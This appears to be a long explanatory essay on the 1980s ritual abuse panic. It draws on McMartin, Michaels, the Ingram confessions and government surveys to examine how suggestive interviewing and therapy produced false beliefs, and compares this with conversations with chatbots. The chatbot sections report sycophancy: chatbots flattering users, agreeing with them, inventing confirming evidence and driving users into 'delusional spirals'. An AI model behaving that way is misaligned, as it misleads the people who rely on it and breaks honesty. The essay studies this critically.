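# What the 1980s Ritual Abuse Panic Teaches About Belief Formation Under Persuasive AI

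## The ritual abuse panic and the question it raises about AI

Between about 1980 and the mid-1990s, thousands of people, mainly in English-speaking countries, came to believe that secret groups were sexually abusing and killing children in satanic ceremonies. Police officers, prosecutors, social workers and psychotherapists acted on the allegations. American courts alone convicted dozens of people, some of whom spent many years in prison. Inquiries on both sides of the Atlantic found almost no evidence that the groups existed. Writers call the episode the satanic panic or the ritual abuse panic.

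The ritual abuse panic is relevant to AI because much of it began in conversation. Children and adults came to describe terrible events after long talks with someone they trusted, who already suspected abuse and kept asking about it. Millions of people now have long conversations with AI programs that tend to agree with them, and some have come to believe false things as a result. Whether this could grow into anything like the panic is an open question.

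### What people alleged, and when

The phrase "ritual abuse" refers to the allegation that groups abused children in ceremonies, which the accusers often called satanic. Using the phrase does not mean accepting the allegation. The alleged acts went far beyond sexual abuse. Waterhouse's (2014) thesis, *Satanic abuse, false memories, weird beliefs and moral panics*, lists drinking blood, sacrificing animals and humans, and impregnating victims to breed babies for sacrifice. Waterhouse is a journalist who began investigating the British claims in 1990 and was among the first to call them a myth, so the thesis is partly an account of the author's own work. It is also one of the fuller chronologies available.

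In 1980 Michelle Smith and the psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder published *Michelle Remembers*, an account of satanic torture in early childhood that Smith came to recall in therapy with Pazder. In the summer of 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, accused an employee of the McMartin preschool of abusing her son. The case grew to seven defendants and ended in 1990 without a conviction (Yuhas, *It's Time to Revisit the Satanic Panic*, 2021). Prosecutors around the United States started dozens of similar cases.

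Noll (2013), in *Speak, Memory*, distinguishes two groups of accusers, children in day-care centres and adults in psychotherapy. Noll, a clinical psychologist, publicly opposed the claims at the time and writes as a participant. The children described recent events, and their accusations went to the police. The adults described events from decades earlier, which they said they had forgotten. Each group's stories made the other's seem more credible.

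The allegations spread overseas from North America. Waterhouse dates the first police investigation there to 1987, in Oude Pekela in the Netherlands. Cases followed in Congleton in England the same year, Sydney in 1988, Christchurch in New Zealand in 1991, Bjugn in Norway in 1992, and Münster and Stockholm in 1993. In Britain the story became national news in March 1990, when the children's charity NSPCC told reporters that seven of its 66 investigating teams had reported examples of ritualistic abuse.

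The panic declined quickly. According to Noll, the American day-care cases subsided after 1993, and by 1994 even the mass media had become critical. Official reviews in Britain and the United States that year found no evidence of organised satanic cults. The American review studied 12,000 accusations, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Study Finds No Proof of Child Abuse by Satanists*. Yuhas reports that American prosecutors charged nearly 200 people during the panic, many of whom eventually went free. Scattered claims have continued.

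### Child sexual abuse was real, and so was its denial

Child sexual abuse was common in the 1980s and is common now, and doubting satanic conspiracies does not mean doubting that. For a long time people in authority refused to acknowledge it. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972, with a new introduction in 2002), the sociologist Stanley Cohen wrote that when children in British residential homes complained, staff, officials and politicians disbelieved them and then covered the matter up. The revelations produced "not panic or even anxiety, but a chilling denial". Waterhouse mentions the British television star Jimmy Savile, about whom the NSPCC had received 500 reports of abuse by June 2014, after his death.

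By 1980, after decades of denial, the American public was beginning to face the sexual abuse of children. The sociologist Mary deYoung told Yuhas that this helped make the country ready for *Michelle Remembers*. Professionals who knew how often adults had wrongly dismissed children had good reason to listen, but some came to feel that questioning a particular story was like joining the deniers.

### Moral panic, and the trouble with "out of proportion"

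A moral panic is public alarm about a group or threat that is out of proportion to the evidence for it. Cohen developed the idea by studying how British newspapers, police and magistrates reacted to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In his description, a group or condition comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, the media stereotype it, accredited experts offer diagnoses, and the threat eventually fades or sinks from view. In a 2002 introduction to the study, Cohen calls the satanic abuse scare one of the purest cases, "superimposed on the very real phenomenon" of childhood sexual abuse and incest.

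The obvious objection is that nobody can call a reaction disproportionate without knowing the size of the threat. In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) asks "Proportionate to what?" and notes that alarmed people will dispute exactly this point. Some critics even argue that the sociologist is only setting one representation of the world against another. Cohen replied that if we know there are about 200 fraudulent asylum seekers a year, the claim that they are flooding the country is out of proportion, whatever one thinks about asylum. Garland agrees where the dispute is about facts, but thinks people will go on differing in their moral judgements of how bad a thing is.

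Measuring a problem can also show that a sceptic is wrong. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, the author of several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet. After looking at the evidence, Jenkins argued that the problem was real and neglected.

Claims of ritual abuse can be tested, because groups that regularly sacrificed people would leave bodies, missing persons and blood. Police in several countries looked for such traces and found none, which counts heavily against the claims. Ordinary sexual abuse often leaves no physical mark and has no witness but the child, so a lack of corroboration (evidence for a claim that does not come from the testimony being checked) is very weak evidence that a particular child was not abused.

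Jean La Fontaine, the anthropologist who led the British inquiry, thought that the term "moral panic" did not fully explain such extreme allegations. The term describes alarm that went beyond the evidence, but it does not explain how a sane and well-meaning person comes to believe such things, or to remember them.

### Recovered memory and false memory

A recovered memory is a memory, usually of abuse, that a person reports after a long period without it, often during therapy. A false memory is a sincere recollection of something that did not happen or happened very differently. A recovered memory may be true or false, and people can also have false memories without any period of forgetting.

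The panic involved both false memories, which people sincerely believed, and lies. One former McMartin pupil told a newspaper years later that he had lied because he thought he would not get out of the room until he gave his questioners what they wanted.

During the panic, many therapists accepted recovered memories as true. Watters (2022), in *The Forgotten Lessons of the Recovered Memory Movement*, recalls therapists who proudly advertised their ability to unearth repressed memories of childhood abuse, and writes that belief in such techniques was widespread in the mental health professions for well over a decade. Experimental psychologists, including Elizabeth Loftus, were sceptical. According to *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the term "misinformation", much of the research on false memory was a response to the panic, though it would be too simple to say that the panic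 inspired Loftus's work.

### Chatbots, sycophancy and persuasive AI

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model. Developers first train the model on text, which makes it good at continuing text fluently but not especially helpful. People then compare or rate its replies, and further training makes the kind of replies they approve of more likely.

Approval is an imperfect proxy for quality, because people often like to hear that they are right and cannot always spot an error. If raters favour agreement even slightly, training will reward it. This produces sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, even if nobody intends it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) notes that sycophantic chatbots also often invent evidence that confirms what the user already thinks.

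The same paper examines the delusional spiral, a long exchange with a chatbot in which the user grows steadily more confident in a false belief. Its examples include Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and came to believe in a metaphysical revelation, and Allan Brooks, who became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, which collects such reports, had documented almost 300 by the time the paper appeared.

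Persuasive AI here means AI whose output changes what people believe, whether or not anyone intended it to. This includes both a program that a campaign deploys to win votes and an office assistant that goes along with an accountant's revelation. The definition is deliberately broad because most of the interviewers and therapists of the 1980s did not think they were persuading anybody.

Alarm about chatbots needs the same scrutiny as any other alarm, and the ritual abuse story should not be used to start a second panic. Three hundred reports do not show how common harm is among users, and a report does not show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, urges people to ask "Compared to what?" whenever they discuss the harms of sycophancy.

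### Three steps from one belief to a public disaster

The panic did its damage in three steps, and the question about AI is whether conversations with chatbots could take a false belief through the same steps.

1. A false belief forms in one person.
2. The belief spreads to other people.
3. Institutions act on it.

In 1990 a six-year-old boy in Rochdale, in the north of England, apparently spoke of ghosts, graves and a baby that was born and killed. The adults around him had a ready explanation, because the idea of satanic abuse had already reached Britain through conferences, books by self-described survivors and a handful of campaigners. Police and social workers took 20 children into care in dawn raids. The police later announced that they had found no evidence of satanism and no grounds for prosecution. The harm came from the adults' belief, almost regardless of what the boy himself believed.

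Each step can happen without the next. A belief can form and go no further, as when one user becomes certain of a mathematical breakthrough that nobody else accepts. It can also spread widely without officials acting on it. Evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence for the next. An experiment in which a chatbot leaves people with a false memory is evidence about how beliefs form but almost no evidence about how they spread, and a survey showing that a false belief is popular does not show that courts or police will act on it.

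### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

The main likeness is in the conversation. In the therapist's office, and often in the interview room, a person talked at length with a patient and trusted partner who asked questions, encouraged and confirmed. A chatbot can play the same role. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* describes the first randomised trial of a fully generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers published in 2025. Participants reported a bond with the program similar to the one patients form with a human therapist, and their depressive symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list. The results are good news for treatment and also a reason to care about what a trusted program confirms, though the trial did not set out to study false beliefs.

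Sycophantic chatbots differ greatly from the interviewers of the 1980s, who sincerely believed in the abuse they were asking about and brought much the same theory to every interview. That shared theory probably helps explain why accusers thousands of miles apart described such similar ceremonies. A sycophantic chatbot mostly takes its theory from the user and strengthens it. On its own, this process should produce many unrelated false beliefs, such as a revelation for one user and a theorem for another, rather than a single story that thousands share. A model that leaned the same way with every user could produce such a shared story.

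Chatbots also talk with people privately, and one model talks with millions at once, while a therapist might see a few dozen clients in a year. No colleague sits in on these conversations and no supervisor reviews them, although the company that runs the chatbot may keep a complete record, which most therapists of the 1980s did not.

Lastly, a chatbot cannot open a prosecution or take a child into care. The people who came to believe in ritual abuse included police officers, social workers and prosecutors, who had the power to act on that belief and did. A belief formed in a private chat can do that kind of damage only if it reaches such people, usually through the user. But officials use chatbots too, and they can act on their beliefs much more directly.

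## Trial and therapy records: how the accusations were produced

In the American cases, courts kept the testimony, a clinic in Los Angeles filmed its interviews with children, and police in Washington State recorded a suspect's confessions. Readers can use these records to trace, sometimes sentence by sentence, how people who had accused nobody came to make an accusation, and what the adults around them did as it happened.

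### One complaint and two hundred letters

According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the McMartin preschool case began on 12 August 1983, when Judy Johnson told police in Manhattan Beach that Ray Buckey, the preschool's only male teacher, had sexually abused her two-year-old son. Police arrested Buckey on 7 September but soon released him because they lacked evidence.

The next day the police chief wrote to about 200 families, describing the suspected crimes and asking parents to question their children about them. According to The Skeptic's *The Satanic Panic and the McMartin pre-school trial* (2024), the chief enclosed a reply form and told parents not to discuss the letter outside the immediate family. John Myers, a law professor who represents abused children, told Yuhas that the letter was "a model of what not to do". Parents began asking questions before anyone with training had spoken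 to the children.

One mother later testified, in an extract published by the online archive Famous Trials, that she had talked to each of her children and "the responses were all negative". She was satisfied that nothing had happened to them. She then took them to Children's Institute International, the clinic that was interviewing McMartin pupils, and spent a day there. An interviewer told her, in effect, that someone had molested her daughter. Her daughter had never mentioned this to her, but the mother believed that the clinic could find out.

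The clinic is usually said to have interviewed about 400 children and judged about 360 of them to be victims. Kee MacFarlane, the social worker who directed its child sexual abuse centre, interviewed 80. She told the jury that she had pieced the events together "like a jigsaw puzzle", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Interviewer's Methods Seen as Key Issue in Preschool Case*. But what one child said became part of the questions for the next, so the children's accounts were likely to agree whether or not they were true.

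### Inside the clinic interviews

Famous Trials' *Transcript of videotaped interviews* contains part of MacFarlane's conversation with an eight-year-old boy, who answered through an alligator puppet. She asked about a game called Naked Movie Star, during which the interviewers believed adults had photographed the children. The boy said he did not remember the game and had only heard someone singing the song. MacFarlane told him that other children knew the same song, which proved he was smart, and suggested he might have seen the game through a window. When he said he had not, she replied, "What good are you? You must be dumb."

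MacFarlane then told him that twenty children had described the game, and invited the puppet to nod if it could remember who took the pictures. The boy made the puppet nod. She called this remarkable and asked if she could pat the puppet on the head. When the boy said the camera was not real and they had only been playing, she answered that the other children had already established that it was real, so he did not have to pretend. He kept calling it a play camera.

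Another interviewer, Dr Astrid Heger, told a six-year-old girl that five classmates, whom she named, had talked about children taking their clothes off. The girl said that she did not remember. Heger told her that the children had been touched and asked her to point to the place on a doll. The girl said several times that she did not know. When Heger asked whether she remembered a touching game, she said no. Heger said, "I don't wanna hear any more no's."

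Even the boy's nod is weak evidence, because he would have had good reason to nod whether or not he had seen the game. By then he knew what the interviewer believed and what other children had supposedly said. He also knew that agreeing brought praise and disagreeing brought an insult.

The former pupil who later said he had lied described the same pressure from the child's side. In *McMartin Preschooler* he recalls that when the interviewers disliked an answer "they would ask again". He also thought his parents wanted him to protect his younger brother and sister, who went to the school too. He was recalling events from about twenty years before, so his memories call for caution, but the tapes support his account.

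Some children later testified to things they had denied at the clinic. *McMartin Boy, 9, Weeps During Cross-Examination*, a Los Angeles Times court report, describes a boy who told a therapist that no sexual touching had taken place and that he did not remember the Naked Movie Star game. He later testified that Buckey had molested him and that he had played the game. When a defence lawyer asked what had made him remember, he began to cry. He may have been too frightened to speak the first time, or he may have learned the answer from the adults, and the transcript fits both explanations.

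### From the clinic to the courtroom

While the clinic worked, Johnson kept calling the district attorney's office with new allegations. According to a prosecutor's notes from February 1984, reproduced on Famous Trials, Johnson said her son had described black candles, a goat, and a teacher killing a baby whose blood the boy had to drink. She also said that a lion had hurt him, that he had flown from Los Angeles to the Palm Springs area, and that Ray Buckey had flown through the air.

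These notes show that prosecutors knew, about a month before the charges, that their original witness was reporting impossible events, though they do not prove that Johnson's first complaint was false. On 23 March 1984, seven staff members appeared in court on more than 100 counts of child molestation, according to broadcasts from the time collected by Retro Report.

Psychiatric Times reports charges of over 300 counts involving more than 100 children. The case shrank before it reached a jury. Prosecutors planned to call 41 children at the preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. In 1986, a week after the judge sent all seven defendants to trial, prosecutors dropped the charges against five, saying the evidence was weak. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the remaining two, Ray Buckey and his mother, Peggy, were on trial for 100 counts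 involving 14 children.

In 1990 the jury acquitted the defendants on some charges and could not agree on the rest. Jurors said they could not determine the truth from the children's testimony. A second trial of Ray Buckey ended without a verdict, and prosecutors gave up after spending $15 million. The interview tapes helped the defence because the jurors could watch them.

### The Michaels interviews and a comparison with ordinary practice

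In 1988 a jury convicted Kelly Michaels of abusing children at Wee Care, the New Jersey nursery where she worked. An appeal court later overturned the verdict. In 1994 the Committee of Concerned Social Scientists, a group of researchers, submitted its *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* to the state's supreme court. The brief discussed how the 20 child witnesses were questioned.

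The excerpts resemble those from McMartin. An interviewer asked one child whether Michaels had made anybody else undress in the music room. The child said no, the interviewer said "Yes", and the child said no again. When an interviewer began a question by assuming that Michaels was hurting the children, the child answered, "Wasn't hurting me. I like her." The same child agreed that a piano bench was a box the children had to urinate in. About ten questions later the child denied this, then identified the box as something else, which the interviewer recognised as a crayon box. The committee noted that interviewers never asked whether the child was pretending or had heard about these events from someone else.

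Short excerpts are weak evidence by themselves, because a critic can search hundreds of pages for the worst exchange. In *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases*, Schreiber, Bellah and colleagues (2006) counted what interviewers did across 54 transcripts. These came from McMartin, the Michaels investigation and, for comparison, sexual abuse cases at an ordinary child protection service.

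The researchers measured how often interviewers:

- introduced new, suggestive information that the child had not mentioned
- offered praise, promises or other rewards
- expressed disapproval or disbelief, or disagreed with the child
- told the child what other people had said
- invited the child to pretend or speculate

All these techniques were more common in the McMartin and Michaels interviews than in the ordinary ones, which rules out the defence that everyone questioned children that way at the time. The comparison cannot show which children were abused, or that a given technique caused a given accusation. Showing causation takes an experiment, and *More than suggestion* (1998) had already reported one based on the McMartin interviews.

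### Michelle Remembers and the methods of therapy

Many adults in therapy had a therapist with a theory, though they usually had no police letter or list of classmates. The best-known example is *Michelle Remembers*. Lawrence Pazder began treating Michelle Smith in Victoria, British Columbia, in 1973. In 1976, depressed after a miscarriage, Smith told him she had something important to say but could not remember what it was. In a later session she screamed for 25 minutes and then spoke in the voice of a five-year-old.

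Over the next 14 months Pazder spent more than 600 hours with Smith, using hypnosis to help her recover memories from 1954 and 1955. Pocketmags' *The Satanic Panic* describes how Pazder encouraged her mind to wander and recorded everything she said. Much of it made little sense, and the two gradually worked the fragments into a story in which Smith's mother gave her to a satanic cult and Satan appeared in person during an 81-day ceremony.

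Smith's story did not hold up when people checked it. School records and former neighbours gave no sign of a long absence when the ceremony supposedly took place. Smith's father denied the accusations against her mother, who had died in 1964. The book does not mention Smith's two sisters. Pazder never went to the police. He and Smith left their spouses and married each other, and the publisher paid them a $100,000 advance for the hardback. Smith may still have been sincere, since a person who spends 600 hours looking for a memory with someone she trusts can easily come to believe what she finds.

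Pazder's sessions combined techniques that other therapists used separately. A hypnotised person often reports more detail than before, including details that never happened, and usually feels more certain of all of it. The vivid detail then convinces both patient and therapist. Guided imagery works in much the same way without a formal trance. The therapist asks the patient to relax, picture a childhood bedroom and describe who comes through the door, and later both may treat the picture as a memory. The risk of this mistake is greatest when the patient starts with no memory of the event, because they have nothing to compare the image with.

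Symptom checklists gave clients a reason to look for forgotten abuse. Popular self-help books listed signs of it such as low self-esteem, trouble sleeping and difficulty with relationships. Many abused people have these problems, but so do many others. Suppose 100 clients have no memory of abuse, but 10 of them were abused. If the list fits 8 of those 10 and half of the other 90, only 8 of the 53 people it fits were abused. These numbers are invented, but most matches will be false whenever the symptoms are common and forgotten abuse is uncommon. Most victims of childhood abuse remember it.

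*Salem's Lot*, in the London Review of Books, shows how a therapist's theory could spread to a case in another country. In 1990 a Swedish psychologist, Anders Svensson, was working with a woman with a learning disability who might have been raped. Valerie Sinason, a psychotherapist in London, agreed to supervise him by phone for an hour each week. The woman spoke of robes, a hurt child and a "red drink", and often used the word "devil". The suggestion that this sounded like ritual abuse came from Sinason, who knew the woman only through translated transcripts and phone calls.

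The same article describes five patients of the British psychiatrist Joan Coleman. Some had told her about sexual abuse long before they mentioned rituals. One retracted her story many times, but Coleman did not report considering other explanations. After Coleman accepted their accounts, the patients' behaviour became more disturbed for a time. These patients may well have been abused, and a therapist who tied that abuse to an impossible conspiracy would have made them harder to believe.

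### Paul Ingram's confessions

Paul Ingram was a sheriff's deputy in Olympia, Washington, and a devout member of a Pentecostal church. His two adult daughters accused him of sexually abusing them, and his colleagues arrested him on 28 November 1988. According to the London Review of Books, which draws on Lawrence Wright's book *Remembering Satan*, Ingram could not remember any abuse but did not deny it. "They wouldn't lie about something like this," he said of his daughters.

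He prayed for guidance and, using a method he had read about in a magazine, imagined entering a warm white fog. Pictures came to him. At first he described them in the conditional, saying he "would've" told his daughter to be quiet. When detectives asked whether he meant he would have or he did, he said he did.

Psychologist Richard Peterson joined the interrogation. When Ingram asked why he had no memory of the crimes, Peterson said that sexual offenders commonly buried such memories because they were too horrible. Under this theory, a lack of memory could not distinguish an innocent man from a guilty one. Detectives gave Ingram's wife and sons the same explanation for their own lack of memories.

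Peterson also asked Ingram about black magic, and a police officer explained that Peterson meant "the Satan cult kind of thing". Ingram's pastor then performed an exorcism. Afterwards Ingram began to see people in robes kneeling around a fire, and remembered sacrificing a black cat. The pastor passed Ingram's confessions on to the family, and at the end of December Ingram's daughter Ericka described robed adults stabbing babies to death in the family's barn. The police dug up the property and found one elk bone.

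In February 1989 prosecutors brought in Richard Ofshe, a sociologist who studied cults. Ofshe suspected that Ingram was imagining whatever people suggested to him. Ofshe made up an accusation that Ingram had forced one of his sons and one of his daughters into a sexual act while he watched. He told Ingram that the two had reported it. Ingram did not remember it. Ofshe told him to use his usual method and sent him back to his cell. The next day Ingram had clear memories and a three-page written confession. Ofshe spent hours trying to get him to take it back, but he refused.

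Ingram pleaded guilty in May 1989 to six counts of third-degree rape, none of which involved satanic ceremonies. Two months later he decided his confessions had been false and asked to withdraw the plea. The judge refused and sentenced him to 20 years in prison. A federal appeal failed, and in 1996 the state's clemency board turned him down.

### What Ofshe's test proves

Psychologists have often cited the Ingram case as proof that interrogators can create false memories. Olio and Cornell, in *The Facade of Scientific Documentation*, checked the court records and found that many accounts had the order of events wrong. Elizabeth Loftus, for example, wrote that Ingram denied everything at first and began to confess after five months. He had confessed to having sex with each of his daughters by the end of the first day, before he met the psychologist or his pastor and before anyone had used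 a relaxation exercise.

Olio and Cornell also argue that Ofshe's invented scene was too close to the real allegations. Detectives told him at the time that sexual contact between the children had already come up. Ericka told him that nothing like his scene had happened, but later that week she told a detective a similar story. The judge also said that Ofshe should have used something totally foreign to the case. Ofshe never gave Ingram a standard test of suggestibility. Ingram's refusal to retract could mean that he was less suggestible than Ofshe supposed, or that he was telling the truth.

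Ofshe made up a scene to test Ingram, who did not remember it that day but wrote a detailed confession to it overnight. After that, nobody could take the detail in his other confessions as a sign that they were true. This badly damages his claims about robes and sacrifices, which had no other support, but does less damage to his first day's confession, which matched what his daughters had already said. There are also good objections to treating the test as proof of his innocence. His daughters had accused him before any interrogation began, one of his sons said at the clemency hearing that Ingram had abused him too, and his response to one invented story cannot show what caused his earlier confessions.

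The psychologists who got the dates wrong were mostly sceptics, and their version was neater than the facts. Olio and Cornell call the result an academic urban legend. Although these psychologists worked on false memories professionally, they repeated the error from one article to the next, apparently without checking the court records.

### Investigators who were also helpers

Many of the people who questioned the children were trying to help them and saw no conflict between helping and investigating. Lou Fonolleras, a state investigator in the Michaels case, conducted 82 interviews with children and 19 with parents in less than seven weeks. He testified that the interview was "in essence the beginning of the healing process", and that he told children about other children's allegations to reassure them they were not alone. At least ten children made their first allegations after he interviewed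 them.

Trying to heal a child presumes that the child has been hurt, so Fonolleras's kindness suggested to the children that they had been. Susan Esquilin, a therapist, said that her goal was to induce the children to discuss sexual abuse. She ran five group sessions for them, and told the first group that they were there because of things that had happened with Kelly. In the McMartin case, too, the clinic that counselled families produced the evidence against the accused. Nobody in these investigations was responsible for checking whether the first complaint was a mistake.

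Professionals also had a theory that let them discount denials. Abused children often do say at first that nothing happened, because they feel fear or shame or want to protect a parent. Some interviewers concluded that they had to keep questioning a child until the child disclosed abuse. But a denial is still weak evidence against abuse. If, for example, six in ten abused children deny it when first asked, and nearly all other children do, a denial cuts the odds of abuse by about 40 per cent. That would not justify closing a case. But an interviewer who treats denial as a symptom of abuse can reach only one conclusion, whatever the child says.

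Witnesses also heard each other's stories. At Wee Care, two weeks after the first allegation, a consultant told a meeting of parents that three children were victims and urged them to find out about their own children. In Olympia, the pastor carried the confessions from the jail to the family home. Matching descriptions of a game from 20 children are strong evidence if the children gave them independently, but may amount to the word of one child, or of nobody, if an interviewer had described the game to each of them. Prosecutors and parents often counted the children without asking how much each had heard beforehand.

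Prosecutors also had political reasons to continue. The Los Angeles district attorney, Robert Philibosian, was campaigning for election when his office charged the McMartin staff, and he lost a few months later. Once a clinic had told hundreds of families that their children were victims, dropping the case would have been politically damaging. We cannot tell anyone's motives from the files, and a prosecutor who sincerely believed the children would have acted the same way. Anna Merlan, who has written a history of conspiracy theories, told Yuhas that the police, prosecutors, psychologists and media all pressured one another to act.

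A chatbot that tries to support a distressed user while answering their factual questions has a conflict much like Fonolleras's. The reassuring answer and the accurate one can differ, and the user may be unable to tell which one they got.

### Ross Cheit's objection

The strongest challenge to this account comes from Ross Cheit, a political scientist at Brown University who spent fifteen years on the trial records. In *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (2014), he argues that journalists, defence lawyers and academic psychologists turned a handful of flawed prosecutions into a story about mass hysteria and ignored significant evidence of abuse.

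In *The Witch-Hunt Narrative*, Cheit worked out when each child said what, and what other evidence existed at that point. In some cases, plausible statements came before the bad interviews. Whittier (2016), reviewing the book for Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books, calls the research deep and meticulous. She also reports Cheit's finding that most cases on published lists of witch-hunts were small with clear corroboration, or never led to a prosecution, or both. On McMartin, Cheit points to medical findings and to earlier complaints about Ray Buckey's behaviour, according to a review in a psychiatric law journal. Buckey has always denied abusing anyone, and two juries failed to convict him.

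The National Center for Reason and Justice, which supports people it believes to be wrongly convicted, published a long rebuttal, *Response to Ross Cheit*, accusing Cheit of factual errors and omissions and of using the tactics of a witch-hunt himself. Academic reviewers were more divided. Bowman (2016) accepted that the trial records held credible evidence of abuse in many of the cases, and also evidence of injustice by untrained or overenthusiastic interviewers. Staller (2017) thought Cheit's method was strong on the court cases but weaker where he attacked research by the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck.

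Cheit answered in 2017 with *A Response to Articles and Commentaries on The Witch-Hunt Narrative*. He corrected one error and otherwise stood by his account. He accused his critics of promoting "mythical numbers" that exaggerate the false convictions. Those critics included James Wood, who helped write the comparison of 54 transcripts. Cheit also defended the evidence in three disputed cases. In one, the Texas case of Fran and Dan Keller, the emergency room doctor had withdrawn the medical evidence, but Cheit called the retraction dubious and incomplete. The Kellers left prison in 2013 after 21 years, and the state later paid them $3.4 million for wrongful conviction.

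Much of this dispute persists because both sides can be right about the same child. Someone may have abused the child, and an interviewer may then have asked questions so leading that no court could tell whether the abuse happened. Cheit's timelines help because they separate what a child said before the pressure from what the child said after it. They give good reason to doubt that every conviction from the period was a miscarriage of justice. They don't support the claims about satanic groups, because Cheit's evidence concerns abuse by particular individuals.

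Nobody can draw up a complete timeline of the Michaels case because investigators did not record their first interviews with any of the child witnesses. The committee of social scientists concluded that, without those recordings, nobody could ever establish whether any abuse had taken place. This finding is a criticism of the investigators and does not prove that Michaels was innocent.

### Famous cases and unknown truths

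The cases in this section are famous because something went badly wrong in them. An interview in which a social worker asked open questions and a child said that nothing had happened did not become news, nor did a therapist who doubted a client's satanic memories and treated her depression. The comparison group in the transcript study is valuable partly because its cases were ordinary.

Exonerations give a wider but still partial view. In *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*, Denne, Sullivan and Neal (2026) coded all 339 known American exonerations for child sexual abuse up to December 2025. Satanic ritual allegations appeared in 15 per cent of them, or about 50 cases, and suggestive questioning in 22 per cent. Both became less common over time. Official misconduct contributed to 44 per cent of the convictions.

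The coders worked from page-long summaries, so their figure for suggestive questioning includes only cases where a summary mentioned it. The registry also misses many wrongful convictions, especially those that attracted little publicity. And a court can exonerate someone because the evidence was defective, without establishing innocence. Denne and colleagues found that the exonerated cases looked much like substantiated ones, with similar patterns of delayed disclosure and repeated abuse. Nearly half of the alleged victims had recanted, but children sometimes recant after real abuse too, often under pressure from their families.

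Therapy left far fewer records than the courts did. Most sessions were private, and usually only the patient and the therapist know what was said. Sessions became public mostly through a book, a prosecution or a lawsuit, so the public ones overrepresent patients who went on to accuse somebody or to sue. These sessions cannot show how many therapists used hypnosis to look for abuse, or how many of their patients came away with no new memories.

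## Surveys and inquiries: how professionals came to believe

In the early 1990s the American and British governments each paid researchers to find out how common allegations of ritual abuse were and whether any evidence supported them.

### The American survey

The psychologist Gail Goodman, of the University of California, Davis, led the American study with Jianjian Qin, Bette Bottoms and Phillip Shaver. The National Center on Child Abuse and Neglect, a federal agency, funded it because claims of ritual abuse had multiplied since McMartin and its officials wanted to know how well founded the claims were. Their report, *Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*, describes five studies, two of them national surveys.

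For the first survey, the team mailed postcards to 19,272 clinical psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers, asking how many cases of ritual or religion-related child abuse they had seen during the 1980s. Religion-related abuse, such as beatings to drive out the devil, refusal of medical care or molestation by clergy, served as a comparison. About 36 per cent, or 6,910, sent a usable answer. Of these, 31 per cent had seen at least one case of either kind, but only 13 per cent had seen an adult who described ritual abuse in childhood, and 11 per cent had seen a ritual abuse case involving a child.

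The second survey went to 21,605 district attorneys' offices, social service departments and police forces. Fewer than 22 per cent sent usable replies, and only 18 per cent of the police forces did. According to Deseret News' *Study finds little proof of satanic abuse* (1994), the clinicians and agencies together reported 12,264 accusations of ritual abuse. The researchers found no clear corroboration in any of them for the most common accusation, that an organised cult had tortured children for years and committed murders.

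The percentages probably overstate how often an ordinary clinician heard such stories. Most people who received the postcard ignored it, and a clinician with a strange case had more reason to reply than one with nothing to report. If nobody who ignored it had seen a case, the share of clinicians who had would fall from 31 per cent to 11 per cent. The sample also included extra psychiatrists who specialised in dissociative disorders, conditions in which a person's memory or identity seems to split.

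The cases were also concentrated among a few clinicians. Most clinicians who had seen any had seen one or two, but 1.4 per cent of them, about 30 people, reported more than a hundred each. According to the Los Angeles Times, 2 per cent of the therapists were treating most of the alleged ritual abuse survivors, and one psychologist reported 2,000 cases. If all of those were ritual cases, that psychologist accounted for about a sixth of the national total.

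An early result from this project changed as people repeated it. Mother Jones' *Devil's Advocates* (1993) correctly reported that 30 per cent of the psychologists who answered had treated ritual or religion-related abuse. But a law journal article, *Satanic cults' ritual abuse of children*, said that 30 per cent had encountered ritual abuse. Kitzinger (1995) made the same error in *Satanic disabuser* and rounded the figure up to a third. Dropping the words "or religion-related" made satanic stories seem more than twice as common among therapists' patients as they were.

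### What clinicians offered as evidence

The team then sent a long questionnaire to the clinicians who had reported a case, asking each to describe up to eight cases. The 720 usable replies gave 1,548 cases, including those of 674 adults and 387 children who alleged ritual abuse. The adults told the more extreme stories. A third of them described acts such as cannibalism, and 28 per cent described women bearing babies for sacrifice.

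The questionnaire asked separately for evidence of the abuse and evidence of the ritual or religious elements, because a child could have been abused even if the ritual details were false. The researchers counted any evidence a clinician offered, regardless of quality. By this count, there was about as much evidence for the ritual elements in ritual cases as for the religious elements in religion-related cases.

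In their written answers, clinicians gave different kinds of evidence for religion-related abuse and ritual abuse. For religion-related abuse, they described a minister convicted after a boy lost an eye in an exorcism, and a priest who reluctantly admitted what he had done. For ritual abuse, most cited the patient's own words or behaviour. One wrote "only patient's disclosure via hypnotherapy". Another cited a checklist of symptoms that included many ordinary childhood behaviours. Some mentioned scars, although nobody had established who made them. In one case, three adult siblings described burns in a pattern, but a medical examination found no scars.

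A few ritual cases did have good evidence. A court convicted a man and a woman who had taken two victims into the desert and frightened them with animal bones. A prosecutor in the South told Goodman about grandparents with black robes and candles whose grandchildren had a sexually transmitted infection. Each case involved one or two offenders who used satanic themes, and none resembled the stereotype of a large, murderous cult. The team concluded that religion-related abuse was more common than satanic abuse.

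The agencies' answers were more mixed. Police, prosecutors and social workers described 739 cases, 412 of them ritual. They reported more physical evidence for the distinctive elements of the ritual cases than for those of the religion-related ones. Most of this evidence was satanic symbols, books and paraphernalia, which show at most that someone was interested in Satan. Courts convicted defendants in the ritual cases nearly as often as in the religion-related ones, which surprised the researchers. Some of these defendants may have abused children without any ritual, and juries may have accepted what the professionals told them. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

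### What belief depended on

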